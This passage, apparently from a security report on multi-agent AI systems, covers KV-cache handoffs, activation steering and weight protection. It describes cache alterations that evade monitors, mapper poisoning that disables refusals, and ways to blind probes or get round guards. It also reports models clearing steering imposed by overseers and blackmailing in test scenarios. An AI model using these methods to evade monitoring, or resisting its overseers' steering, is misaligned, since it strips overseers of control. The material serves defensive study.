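An operator cannot predict these outcomes from how well the mapper fits. For two of the pairs, the mapper explained 84% of the variation in the target's keys. One pair kept 93% of its accuracy on a commonsense test in both directions. The other kept 94% from the small model to the large one but only 37% from the large model to the small one. Errors do a lot of harm in parts of the cache that get heavy weight in the target's attention, and little harm elsewhere. An operator therefore needs to test a mapper on the tasks it will serve.

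When a mapper works, it saves a lot of time. Qwen3-32B took about 7 seconds to read 32,768 tokens, while the mapper converted Qwen3-14B's cache in 0.28 seconds. If the models run on different machines, the cache must also be sent over the network. By the formula above, Qwen3-14B's cache for that many tokens takes up about 5.4 GB. A 100-gigabit-per-second link would move it in under half a second, but a 10-gigabit link would need more than 4 seconds, which would cancel most of the time saved.

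The mapper also needs its own row in the access matrix, since it reads the source's whole cache and writes the target's. In these tests it has between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters. Baser and colleagues found that tampering with the texts used to fit a mapper can plant a hidden trigger that switches off the target's refusals, while the mapper still passes ordinary checks of fit and usefulness. Write access to a mapper or its fitting data therefore needs the same protection as write access to a model's weights.

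### Altered caches that a text monitor misses

Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, studied what happens when one agent is dishonest. In their design, a planner works out what evidence a question needs. Several specialists hold different parts of the evidence, and each sends a short text statement and its full KV cache to a coordinator, which writes the answer. A verifier can reject a specialist after reading its statement, but it cannot inspect the cache.

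When the specialists were honest, the coordinator, running Qwen3-4B, answered 22 of 65 questions exactly right with caches and 15 with text statements alone. That difference could be chance, but the gain was clear on a larger set of 7,405 questions, where accuracy rose from 24.4% to 45.0%. Each of the 65 questions required about 279 MB of cache, or roughly 1,900 tokens.

The comparison somewhat favours caches because a specialist's cache contains all its evidence, while its text statement is a short summary. When a single model received all the evidence as text, it answered 18 of the 65 questions correctly, which closes about half the gap. Longer messages might therefore provide part of the benefit.

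Brito and Baquero then gave an attacker control of one specialist's cache. Without interference, the system answered 21 questions correctly in that run. When the attacker replaced the specialist's wordless reasoning with random numbers, or greatly enlarged the existing numbers, the coordinator got every question wrong, even though the specialist's text statement remained plausible. Letting the verifier filter the statements raised the number of correct answers to only 10 after the first attack and 9 after the second. Comparable interference with the text-only system did no visible harm, though the two kinds of tampering are hard to equate.

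A specialist that argued for a wrong answer did less damage overall. The coordinator still got 15 questions right, but it gave the attacker's preferred answer on 27. The verifier again helped little, rejecting 33 of the 65 dishonest specialists and 89 honest ones.

A monitor can look at the caches instead of the text. Brito and Baquero tried rejecting any specialist whose cache contained unusually large numbers. This caught every crude attack without rejecting an honest specialist. But an attacker who also had the coordinator's weights could design an alteration of normal size for each question. These alterations left 5 correct answers out of 65, and the check rejected none of them. A detector trained to recognize malicious caches did no better against an attacker who knew about it.

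It is less certain how much access such an attack requires. Brito and Baquero found little damage when they reused alterations designed for other questions, but *KVMARK* cites an earlier study in which a single prepared alteration kept 92% of its effect on new inputs. So an operator should not assume that an attacker needs the coordinator's weights.

### Seals and watermarks

Brito and Baquero had more success with HMAC, a standard security method that uses a secret key to detect changes to data. The sender attaches a manifest that names the specialist, session and model and includes fingerprints of the text statement and the cache. It also attaches a code computed from the manifest and the key. The coordinator repeats the calculation and refuses the cache if anything differs. This would protect the integrity of the unencrypted transfers between vLLM machines described earlier, though not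 their secrecy.

The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. These results come from replays that used stored descriptions of the caches, because the original experiments had not saved the caches in full. In separate tests on real caches, the check detected a change to a single number.

The coordinator also needs a rule for what to do after it rejects a specialist. On the 65 questions, ignoring the rejected specialist gave 22 correct answers, while using its text statement instead gave 12. On a sample of 100 questions from the larger set, using the text statement did slightly better, so the right choice probably depends on the task.

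A valid seal proves that the cache came from a holder of the key and that nobody changed it on the way. It doesn't prove that the contents are trustworthy, because a compromised specialist can correctly seal a malicious cache. HMAC is also limited in a large system because it uses the same key to create and check seals, so every component that can verify a seal can also forge one. With a public-key signature, components could verify seals without being able to create them.

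KVMARK watermarks the cache by adding a faint pattern to its keys and values that only someone with the secret key can find. The operator holds a master secret and derives a different secret key from it for each agent. In tests on a four-agent pipeline, the verifier recognized all 1,500 marked handoffs and raised no false alarms. Accuracy on maths problems was 92.4% with the watermark and 92.0% without it.

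Unlike a seal on the whole cache, the watermark can show which layers an attacker altered, and it stays in the cache as later agents add to it. When an attacker altered 17 of a model's 36 layers, the verifier identified exactly those 17. A monitor can also check an early agent's contribution at the end of the chain, which worked in all 500 trials after three handoffs. Because the key also depends on the input, the verifier rejected 99.8% of attempts to reuse an old cache for a new question.

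Like the manifest, KVMARK does not fully protect against a dishonest sender. An agent that holds its own key can mark a malicious cache, and later checks only partly address this. Keeping the key and the marking code in a separate component that the agent cannot control would help, but that component would still mark whatever the agent gave it unless it also recomputed the cache.

### Why safety training does not carry over

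Suppose the coding assistant's subagent reads the web page and, instead of writing a summary, passes its KV cache to the main model through a mapper. Baser and colleagues found that the main model then loses most of its protection against prompt injection, even when nobody has altered the cache and every component works as intended.

The receiving model was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers trained to ignore instructions inside text marked as untrusted. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters read the text and passed its cache to Meta-SecAlign through one of eight mappers. The attacker needed only to write something that the smaller model would read. When Meta-SecAlign read the text itself, it followed 0.4% of the planted instructions. After a handoff, it followed 26–30% with the four mappers fitted on web text and 44.2% with one fitted on conversations. One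 mapper kept the rate at 1.9%, but largely because the model refused many requests.

Baser and colleagues removed the mapper to test whether its errors explained the result. Meta-SecAlign is a modified version of Llama 3.1 8B, so it can use the ordinary model's cache directly. When the ordinary model read the text and Meta-SecAlign wrote the answer, Meta-SecAlign followed 31.9% of the planted instructions, compared with 34.7% for the ordinary model alone.

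The protection comes mostly from how the trained model encodes what it reads. It learned in training to represent words from an untrusted page differently from words in the user's request. In a handoff, a model without this training has already encoded the text, so the trained model receives keys and values that lack this distinction. A more accurate mapper would not solve the problem, because it would reproduce the untrained model's encoding more faithfully.

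A handoff can similarly weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Baser and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and mappers. In 13 of them, the target answered harmful requests significantly more often after a handoff, by up to 24.6 percentage points, without any attack. A few of the Llama mappers had the opposite effect.

The results were worse when the attacker could choose the source model. Baser and colleagues substituted publicly available versions whose publishers had modified them not to refuse requests. Harmful answers from the target rose by 16 to 45 points in all 24 combinations. The target's general knowledge remained good, so a routine test of its abilities would probably not reveal the substitution. In a system with cache handoffs, anyone allowed to replace the subagent's model can also weaken the main model's safeguards.

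### A guard on the receiving side

Baser and colleagues propose a small network called HandoffGuard, which adjusts every mapped cache entry before the target uses it. They trained it to make the target's reply match the one the target would have given if it had read the prompt itself. HandoffGuard has about 10 million parameters for a target of 14 billion, and on long prompts it adds 4–8% of the time a full prefill would take.

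The guard brought the rate of harmful answers to within 4.5 points of normal when tested against the altered source models it had trained on. It worked less well against prompt injection. The share of planted instructions that the target followed fell from 29.6% to 10.0%, but the target achieved this by refusing 24.2% of the contaminated inputs, compared with 7.4% without the guard. A user whose bug report links to a contaminated page might get no patch. This is safer than a hijacked patch, but it gives anyone who can edit the page a way to stop the work. A stricter version of the guard blocked every planted instruction but refused 94% of contaminated inputs and 18% of clean ones.

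The guard's weights have to stay secret. An attacker who had them and could retrain the source model got harmful answers to 73–88% of requests, even through the stricter guard. When the attacker did the same retraining without the guard's weights, the rate was only 9–12% on the two model pairs tested.

During the successful attack, a probe measuring the target's tendency to refuse gave readings at or near the normal level for harmful requests. The target's activations still represented the request as harmful, but the mapped cache made the target start with a compliant opening, which it then continued. A monitor that relied on this probe would have shown nothing unusual.

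### Private information in shared caches

Even when every agent is honest, a cache can contain information that the receiver should not have. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) gave agents private inputs and trained a decoder to reconstruct those inputs from the caches the agents exchanged. In a test with four copies of Qwen3-4B, the decoder succeeded 87.1% of the time.

Restricting what agents may write did little to prevent this. One existing method trains agents to keep private details out of their output, but the decoder still succeeded 84.5% of the time because it reads the cache instead. Adding random noise to the caches cut the rate to 33.2%, but the agents' helpfulness score fell from 0.780 to 0.285.

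LCGuard trains a function that changes each cache before the sender passes it on. Training is a contest between two sides. The decoder tries to reduce its reconstruction error, and the function tries to reduce

task error − β × reconstruction error

so that the caches stay useful for the task but become hard to decode. A larger β gives more weight to privacy. With this protection, the decoder's success rate fell to 21.6% and helpfulness only to 0.710. The function worked better when it trained against a decoder that could see every cache in the system than when each agent's function trained separately. Details that reveal little in one cache can apparently be combined with those in another.

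By these numbers, about one private input in five is still exposed, and an attacker with a stronger decoder might recover more. The results for Gemma 2 9B are similar. The results for Llama 3.1 8B add little because they show the same helpfulness and attack rates for two benchmarks, which is probably a copying error. Asif and colleagues have so far tested only agents that share a model. Their method also depends on the sender to apply the function.

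The simplest way for a receiver to check a cache is to recompute it from the original text, but LCGuard is supposed to hide that text. An operator who wants both privacy and verification would need a trusted third component that may read the text, verify the cache and pass on the protected version.

### When text is worth its cost

Agents that exchange only text also face these problems. A planted instruction can survive in a written summary, and a dishonest specialist can lie in its messages. But the receiving model does its own encoding of the text, so its training against injection applies, and a monitor or an investigator can read the same words it received.

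Prefix caching already saves much of the prefill computation that passing caches would save when several agents run the same model on one server and their prompts begin with the same text. The server computes the shared cache from the text, so the receiver does not have to trust a cache from another agent. Prefix caching does not help when the models differ or when the shared text comes after different instructions, and it has the timing leaks described earlier.

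Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with text agents on vLLM, using prefix caching, and LatentMAS was still 2.6 to 7 times as fast. They attribute this mainly to the wordless reasoning, which nobody can read and which replaced thousands of written tokens with a few dozen steps. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that turns these steps into text, but the text may omit or misstate what influenced the next agent, as the natural-language descriptions of activations sometimes did.

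The evidence favours passing text between agents that read web pages, emails or other material from strangers. In LatentMAS's tests, agents that passed caches were only a few per cent more accurate than agents that passed text, while Baser and colleagues found that a cache handoff could raise the success rate of planted instructions from almost zero to between a quarter and a half. Text is also favoured between agents from different organisations, because the receiver cannot know which model produced a cache. LatentMAS's accuracy tests used models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of what a much larger model would gain.

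Cache handoffs are easier to justify when one operator runs copies of one model on its own material and can check the final answer, for example by running tests on a program. Even then, the operator should seal each cache and keep the input that produced it, so that an investigator can rerun the sender. The agents should not be allowed to decide to switch from text to caches. If they were, a monitor that reads their messages could miss what they passed in caches and show no sign of a fault.

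## Who may steer a model's activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, whereas a cache handoff changes what the receiving model has already read. Operators can use steering to correct faults, and intruders can use it to cause them. In two recent experiments, researchers let models control their own steering.

### Adding a vector

Most steering uses one formula. At a chosen layer, software replaces the activation h with

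h′ = h + αv

where the vector v is a direction linked to some behaviour and α is the strength. To find v, researchers usually run the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect and subtract the average activations. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used 224 short passages about contentment, absorption in work, relief or serenity and 224 about distress, frustration, weariness or dread. They then removed the ten directions in which neutral text varies most, so that v would carry less irrelevant variation.

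A larger α has a stronger effect, but *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) warns that it also makes random output more likely. No single value of α is safe for every model. Vogel, who studies introspection in language models, points out in an online comment that strengths are not comparable between vectors, or even between differently trained versions of one model. Berg and Kaiser avoid this problem by measuring strength as a fraction of the typical length of a model's activations, and they set the limit at the point where the text stops being coherent. A permission to steer could name the vector and the layers, and use the same measure to set a maximum length for αv relative to h.

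### Conditional steering

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests may also make it refuse harmless ones if the server applies it to everything. Conditional steering checks the model's state first. In an example that Blum and colleagues wrote for ORIGAMI, the application reads the activation at layer 12 and compares it with a condition vector c. If the two are similar enough, it adds a refusal vector r at layers 15 to 23:

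if cos(h₁₂, c) > θ, then h′ₗ = hₗ + αr for l = 15, …, 23

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A small area of GPU memory holds the result of the check until the later layers use it. ORIGAMI's compiler rejects an application unless it computes its condition at an earlier layer than the write.

The threshold θ needs as much protection as the refusal vector. A cosine is never greater than 1, so anyone who can set θ to 1 can switch the safeguard off without write access to any activation. Setting θ below −1 applies the refusal vector on every request.

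### Why the order of reads and writes matters

Suppose a monitor's probe and a steering vector act at the same layer. Before the sigmoid, the probe's score is w·h + b if it reads first. If it reads after the write, the score is

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

Suppose the first part is 1.5 and the steering adds −3. The probe then outputs 0.82 if it reads before the write and 0.18 if it reads after. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the request triggers an alarm only if the probe reads first.

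A probe for planted instructions should usually read the activations before a safety correction, because the correction might hide the evidence that the page was malicious. A probe that checks whether the model is about to comply should read them after the correction, because later layers compute from the corrected activations. A trusted component that reads the activations at both points can recover the edit αv exactly by subtracting the earlier activations from the later ones.

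In ORIGAMI, applications at the same layer run in the order in which the operator lists them. Anyone who can reorder that list can change what a monitor reads, even without rights over the monitor itself. The model's structure fixes the order between layers, so a probe at layer 12 cannot detect a write at layer 15 during the same pass. The write also does not reach layer 12 through the cache when the model processes later tokens, because layer 12 uses only its own keys and values. It can affect layer 12 only by changing the text the model writes. This keeps the refusal example's corrections from directly disturbing its own check, but it also means that a monitor at layer 12 misses tampering at later layers.

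The order of two writes can matter as well. Two additions give the same sum either way round. But some steering methods remove a direction, using

h′ = h − (h·r)r

where r has length 1. If this runs after the refusal vector, it erases the correction. If it runs first, the correction survives. A safety correction should therefore come after any write by a less trusted component, and that component should have no write access at later layers.

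### Steering through extra cache entries

The KV cache offers another way to steer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, take a short piece of guidance, such as a personality description or some hints for solving physics problems, and run it through the model in advance. From the resulting activations they compute keys and values with the model's own matrices. At a few selected layers, the model then consults these entries along with those of the real prompt:

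K* = [K_prompt, K_added],  V* = [V_prompt, V_added]

A steering vector adds the same amount whatever the model is working on, whereas an added cache entry strongly affects the model only when its key matches the model's current query. The guidance never appears in the transcript. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method used 5 of 48 layers, so each added entry took about a tenth of the space of a prompt token.

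On university-level physics problems, Qwen3 scored 76.9% with hints in the cache, 75.4% with hints in the prompt and 73.9% with none. The method also changed Qwen3's style in the middle of a conversation. On a scale of how far replies had moved to the new style, it scored 0.816, compared with 0.526 for a steering vector and 0.438 for a prompt. However, its replies were rated lower for quality than the prompt's, at 7.75 against 8.54. With Llama 3.1 8B, the steering vector changed the style slightly more than the method did.

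Permission to add cache entries should count as permission to steer. A monitor that reads only the conversation would miss an instruction that an intruder added to the cache. The server could catch simple cases by checking that the model uses no more entries at any layer than there are tokens in the text. That check would not detect a vector added to the activations, because this leaves the number of entries unchanged.

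### Operators and monitors

An operator can steer a running model immediately, without retraining it, and can limit the steering to certain requests or switch it off. One important use is safety testing, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model that its developers trained to use a particular Python feature during tests but not in deployment. A steering vector made it act during tests as if it were deployed. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses Anthropic's use of steering before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The steering reduced how often the model said that it was in a test.

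A steering vector often changes more than its name suggests. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors built for five supposedly separate agent traits all mainly moved the model along one axis, from deference towards independent action. An operator who steers an agent towards more initiative may therefore also make it ask for permission less often. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers* reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B with flattery features raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering it with scheming features did.

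The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a more awkward side effect of steering when it ran a test like Anthropic's on GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Smith's AI-generated news summary of the work, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes a control vector built from two sentences about a book on a top or bottom shelf. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to no blackmail and to frequent remarks that the scenario was a test. The effect was about as large as that of a vector meant to suppress the model's awareness of being tested.

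A change in behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence that the model had been hiding something. Evaluators would need to compare the change with the spread of results from many unrelated vectors. The UK AISI team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detected real changes in behaviour under test. The effects of steering also vary with the setting. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that a vector for "an automated grader will check this" made a model more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly better behaved in one about blackmail. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task.

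In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how much a model's activation changes when its prompt contains a clear example of a task instead of a scrambled one. Steering by that amount did almost nothing. The steering vectors that worked were 26 times as large as that change in Llama and 77 times as large in Qwen. They tested only one task per model, but if this is common, effective steering pushes a model into states it would hardly ever reach by itself, which may help explain why steering also changes behaviours it wasn't meant to change.

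A sentence in the prompt sometimes works better than steering. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), telling a model that it was not being tested almost eliminated the behaviour that its developers had tied to tests, and steering vectors were less effective. A prompt also leaves a record that anyone can read. If an operator needs steering, the monitor could be allowed to switch on an approved vector at a fixed strength, but not to supply its own. An intruder who took over the monitor might then cause needless refusals, but could not steer the model towards anything else.

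### Another agent

One agent might be able to steer another if the server accepts steering settings in requests, or if the two share a cache. The agent being steered may have no way to tell, because the next layer receives only h′, the sum of the model's own activation h and the added vector v. A different h and v could have produced the same sum.

Shih and colleagues trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. At one step, they altered the model's activations for the state it had just written, but not the text itself. The model then applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. Comparable edits in random directions had this effect about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had not simply pushed the model towards a fixed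 answer. Anyone reading the text would see a correct state followed by an unexplained mistake.

Berg and Kaiser found a similar effect on choices. They first had each model describe two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", without steering. They then processed the same text again, steering the model only during the passages about one zone, which changed the KV cache. Finally, they turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely to. The effect was robust in five of seven open models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

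Models can sometimes identify steering from the traces it leaves. In *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (2026), Black and Bloom of UK AISI steered a model during part of a conversation, stopped, and asked it to pick the vector from ten options. Qwen3-32B was close to chance without the cache entries computed during steering, and including them raised the probability it gave to the right answer by up to 14.3 percentage points. The model was still usually wrong, even though the test revealed that a vector had been applied, which an agent under attack would not be told.

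Asking a model whether it is being steered works poorly when the steering is strong. Vogel found that a model under extreme steering answered yes half the time, but it also answered yes to half of the unrelated control questions. Special training can make models much better at detecting steering, but it doesn't make them harder to steer. It is safer for the server to record every write to a model's activations and to give no agent the right to steer another. An agent can instead influence another by sending it a message, which a monitor can read.

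### The model itself

Black and Bloom also gave two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, tools to steer themselves. The models could choose from 40 vectors with names such as "focused", "melancholic" and "caffeine", set the dose and clear the effects. When they could explore freely, both models picked "creative", "focused" and "curious" most often.

In early trials, the models often steered themselves so strongly that they could no longer call the tool for clearing the steering, and some got stuck in repetitive loops. The researchers added a monitor, which they called a trip sitter. The first time a model's text broke down, the monitor cleared the steering, and the second time it ended the session. A model that steers itself can evidently lose the ability to stop, so such a system needs an off switch that another component controls.

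Self-steering did not make the models better at their work. In about 1,000 runs on school maths problems, neither model used the tools unless the instructions required it. When the models did use them, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B's hardly changed. But when a simulated user sarcastically rejected every answer, Qwen3-8B steered itself in up to 68% of runs. Across all the tests with a rejecting user, its second most common choice was "dumbed_down", which it had never picked when exploring freely. These results don't suggest that a working agent benefits from being allowed to steer itself, though Black and Bloom did most of the work in two or three days at a hackathon, so the details may not hold up.

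Berg and Kaiser tested whether a model would remove steering imposed by someone else. They told OLMo-2-32B that an "adjustment" was affecting it, but not what the adjustment did, and gave it separate tools to apply and clear it. The model cleared negative steering on about 35% of turns at full strength and about 21% at half strength, compared with about 7% for random vectors and 4–5% for positive ones. In one case, it cleared the steering in the same turn that it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. It showed little sign of seeking out positive states. It applied positive steering to itself in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had not been steered beforehand, a difference that could be due to chance.

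### Whether a model may undo its overseers' steering

Turning steering off does not fully undo its effects. The keys and values that the model computed while steered stay in the cache and, as the zone experiment showed, can keep affecting its choices. The server can rebuild the cache from the text without steering, but the text still includes anything the model wrote while steered. When Berg and Kaiser let models write about a zone while steered and then rebuilt the cache, that writing alone still shifted the later choice. To reverse everything, the server has to return to a point before steering began and discard what followed.

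Overseers have good reason not to give a model a tool that resets steering. If an operator steers the coding assistant to stop it from writing malware, the assistant could use the tool to remove that safeguard. The tool would also defeat steering that hides the signs of a test. Neither experiment tested whether models would remove a safety correction. OLMo-2 mostly left random vectors in place, which is mildly reassuring, but a model might reset a correction that happened to overlap with the negative direction, for reasons unrelated to safety.

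The argument for giving models some way out of steering is about their welfare. Nobody knows whether language models have experiences. If they do, a vector built from descriptions of dread might cause suffering, and a server could apply it to millions of requests. Researchers who study animals treat efforts to escape a state as evidence that the state is bad for the animal, and OLMo-2 made such efforts more often as the negative steering grew stronger. Its tendency to choose according to these hidden states appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a training stage that uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. Berg and Kaiser argue that learning the behaviour in training does not count against interpreting it as a sign of welfare, because animals also learn through reward which states to avoid.

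This evidence is much weaker than similar evidence from an animal would be. OLMo-2's own gloomy replies were in its context and may have caused the effect, since the removal test did not separate the text from the cache. It is also unclear whose state the steering creates. When Berg and Kaiser changed the zone stories to describe a visitor called Maya, steering during Maya's visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering during the model's visits. The model seems to have stored a fact about the place rather than a memory of how it felt there. Given a free choice, Qwen3-8B picked negative vectors about three times as often when the steering was real as when it was fake, which doesn't fit the idea that it simply avoids bad states. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether the models experience anything.

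Black and Bloom were also uncertain, but they felt uneasy about some of their own trials, in which the "desperate" vector produced confused and frightened text. They recommend that future experimenters consider asking for the model's agreement first and giving it a way to end the session. A way to end the session could also work in deployed systems. The model could stop or ask a person to review the steering, but it could not continue unsteered. Stopping would end a possibly bad state without leaving an uncorrected model running. However, users would lose unfinished work, and a model could quit a test it was about to fail, so evaluators would have to count exits as results.

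An exit tool is not enough by itself, because steering can affect whether the model uses it. Black and Bloom's models sometimes could not call the tool that would have helped them, and a vector for contentment might remove any tendency to leave. Someone outside the model therefore has to watch for signs of trouble and be able to stop the steering. When researchers impose negative states only to study them, no safeguard depends on the steering, so they could let the model switch it off with little downside.

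## Who may copy, load or change weights

Steering stops when the server stops adding the vector, though traces remain in the cache and the text. A change to the weights lasts until somebody restores the old file, and it affects every request in the meantime. Few components need that power. "Access to the weights" can mean any of four rights:

| Right | What the holder can do | Who needs it in the coding assistant |
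|---|---|---|
| Run the model | send a prompt and receive an answer | the agent program |
| Copy the weights | read the file and take it elsewhere | the inference server and the training job, and only to load the file |
| Load an adapter | add extra weights for some or all requests | the operator's release process |
| Change the weights | replace the numbers themselves | the training job |

A company that sells a model through an API lets customers run it but not copy it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the weights, so a company can put them behind an interface that makes copying difficult. Customers can still train an imitation on the model's answers, so RAND suggests limiting how many requests anyone can make with the same credentials.

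Permission to load any adapter is close to permission to change the weights. A LoRA adapter replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices (a scaling constant is left out here). If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With a width of 16, B and A together contain only 32,000. For any request that uses the adapter, the model behaves exactly as if somebody had edited W. The difference is that the original file stays intact, so unloading the adapter restores the model.

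### One copy of the weights, many agents

An inference server keeps one copy of W in GPU memory and uses it for every request. If a training job changes the matrix that produces keys, it changes the keys of every token that any agent processes from then on. The same write would alter any monitor that runs on that copy, such as a second instance of the main model used as a text monitor, even if the access matrix lists the model and the monitor in separate rows. The monitor should run from its own weight file, which the training job should have no right to change.

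A weight change also makes saved caches out of date. The prefix-cache labels described earlier depend only on the text, so a server that does not clear its cache after an update could combine keys from the old model with queries from the new one.

Restoring the old weights file fixes only the model's later answers. Patches the altered model wrote, notes it left in long-term memory and training data made from its answers all remain. To find them, an operator needs a log of which version of the weights produced each output.

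### What auditors and thieves gain from the weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) lists mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers, among the tasks that need direct access to weights. An auditor with the weights can run the model without its outer filters, collect activations at any layer and build the probes and oracles described earlier. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy to test for abilities the model does not normally show. All of this can be done without taking the weights file away. The auditor's code could run next to the weights and send back only results, but someone would then have to check both the code and the results.

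Someone who steals a model's weights gets the product of the whole training run. RAND cited reports that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. It estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for about 15 trillion tokens. The stolen copy runs without a monitor. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model.

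Stolen weights also help an attacker carry out the KV cache attacks described earlier, both to recover a user's text and to design alterations that get past checks.

### Security levels since 2024

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five security levels. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, it identified 38 distinct ways to attack. The first level covers basic precautions. The others look like this:

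| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a rule for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | outsiders using common methods | keep every copy on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | crime syndicates and insiders | several people must authorise sensitive access |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state groups | hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | keep weights on a completely isolated network |

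In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The experts agreed on the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND studied only theft and imitation, not the integrity of the weights, so a company could meet many of its recommendations and still let too many components write to them. Google applies RAND's security levels to unauthorised modification as well. It recommends "2+", which is SL2 with added protection against insiders, for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on AI capabilities, at a similar cost. Google stops at SL3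 for acceleration partly because it expects the speed-up to come from systems of models built into workflows, which would make the weights alone worth less to a thief.

These levels are recommendations, and Google can accept a lower one if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, Anthropic also turned SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. It did not lower any existing protection.

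Both companies argue that strict security does little good unless competitors adopt it too. This is reasonable when several companies have equally capable models, since a thief will choose the least protected one. It is much less convincing for a company with the most capable model, because a thief cannot get an equally capable one anywhere else.

Outsiders can check only part of what the companies do. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company uses a separate framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and that framework covers how it protects weights. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details that could help attackers, but all full-time employees and the board can read the full text. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for external reviewers of the company's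 risk reports, which is a sensible way to check claims that a company cannot publish.

### Limits on outgoing data

Frontier models are large, and that makes them slow to steal if little data can leave the building. Suppose a group of servers sends out 10,000 tokens of text per second, at about 4 bytes each, and hardware caps outgoing traffic at that rate of 40 kB per second. The time to copy a file is its size divided by the rate:

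- **A model of 1 TB:** about 290 days
- **Gemma 4 31B, at 62 GB:** about 18 days
- **An adapter of 35 MB:** about 15 minutes

A cap can therefore give a company months to notice the theft of a very large model, but it hardly protects an adapter. The cap also affects monitoring, because the residual stream of Gemma 4 31B takes up about 645 kB per token across its 60 layers, roughly 160,000 times as much as the text. A monitor that needs raw activations would have to run inside the protected area and send out only scores.

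Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would seriously obstruct legitimate work.

Thiergart and colleagues have since built a draft standard around them. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In their design, each set of frontier weights sits in a "weight enclave" inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed code runs there, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. People have to carry anything over that limit out on encrypted storage devices.

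The draft would make it hard to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media. They leave open whether encrypted links could be safe enough instead.

### What trusted hardware can prove

Trusted hardware protects weights from the machine's own operating system. AgenTEE, the design for personal devices described in the first section, lets a model's owner send weights to a computer that somebody else controls. The owner first starts an isolated virtual machine from a public image that contains no secrets. Trusted firmware measures the software and signs a statement of what is running, a step called attestation. The owner checks the statement before sending the weights over an encrypted connection. Abdollahi and colleagues estimate that the owner has to trust about 27,000 lines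 of firmware, rather than the roughly 300,000 lines of the hypervisor, the program that normally manages virtual machines.

Their design does not cover physical attacks or side channels, such as timing or power use, that leak information. Data centres have similar gaps. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on protections in the main processor, and that vendors do not claim their commercial designs withstand physical attack. They also warn that current chips cannot stop someone from covertly extracting data by combining permitted operations. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this technology was a strategic next step. It has improved, but it is not yet enough by itself for SL5.

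Attestation proves which software is running. If that software accepts weight updates from any caller, an attacker can replace the weights, and the hardware will protect the new ones just as it protected the originals.

### How training writes to a running server

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training makes its successful answers more likely. The work usually alternates between a training job and an inference server:

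1. The training job sends the current weights to the server.
2. The server generates answers to a batch of practice tasks.
3. A grader, which may be a test program or another model, gives each answer a reward.
4. The training job adjusts the weights and sends the new ones to the server.

A simplified form of the adjustment is

θ′ = θ + η · Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇log p(yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, yᵢ is one answer, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. The term ∇log p(yᵢ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely, and η sets the size of the step. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely.

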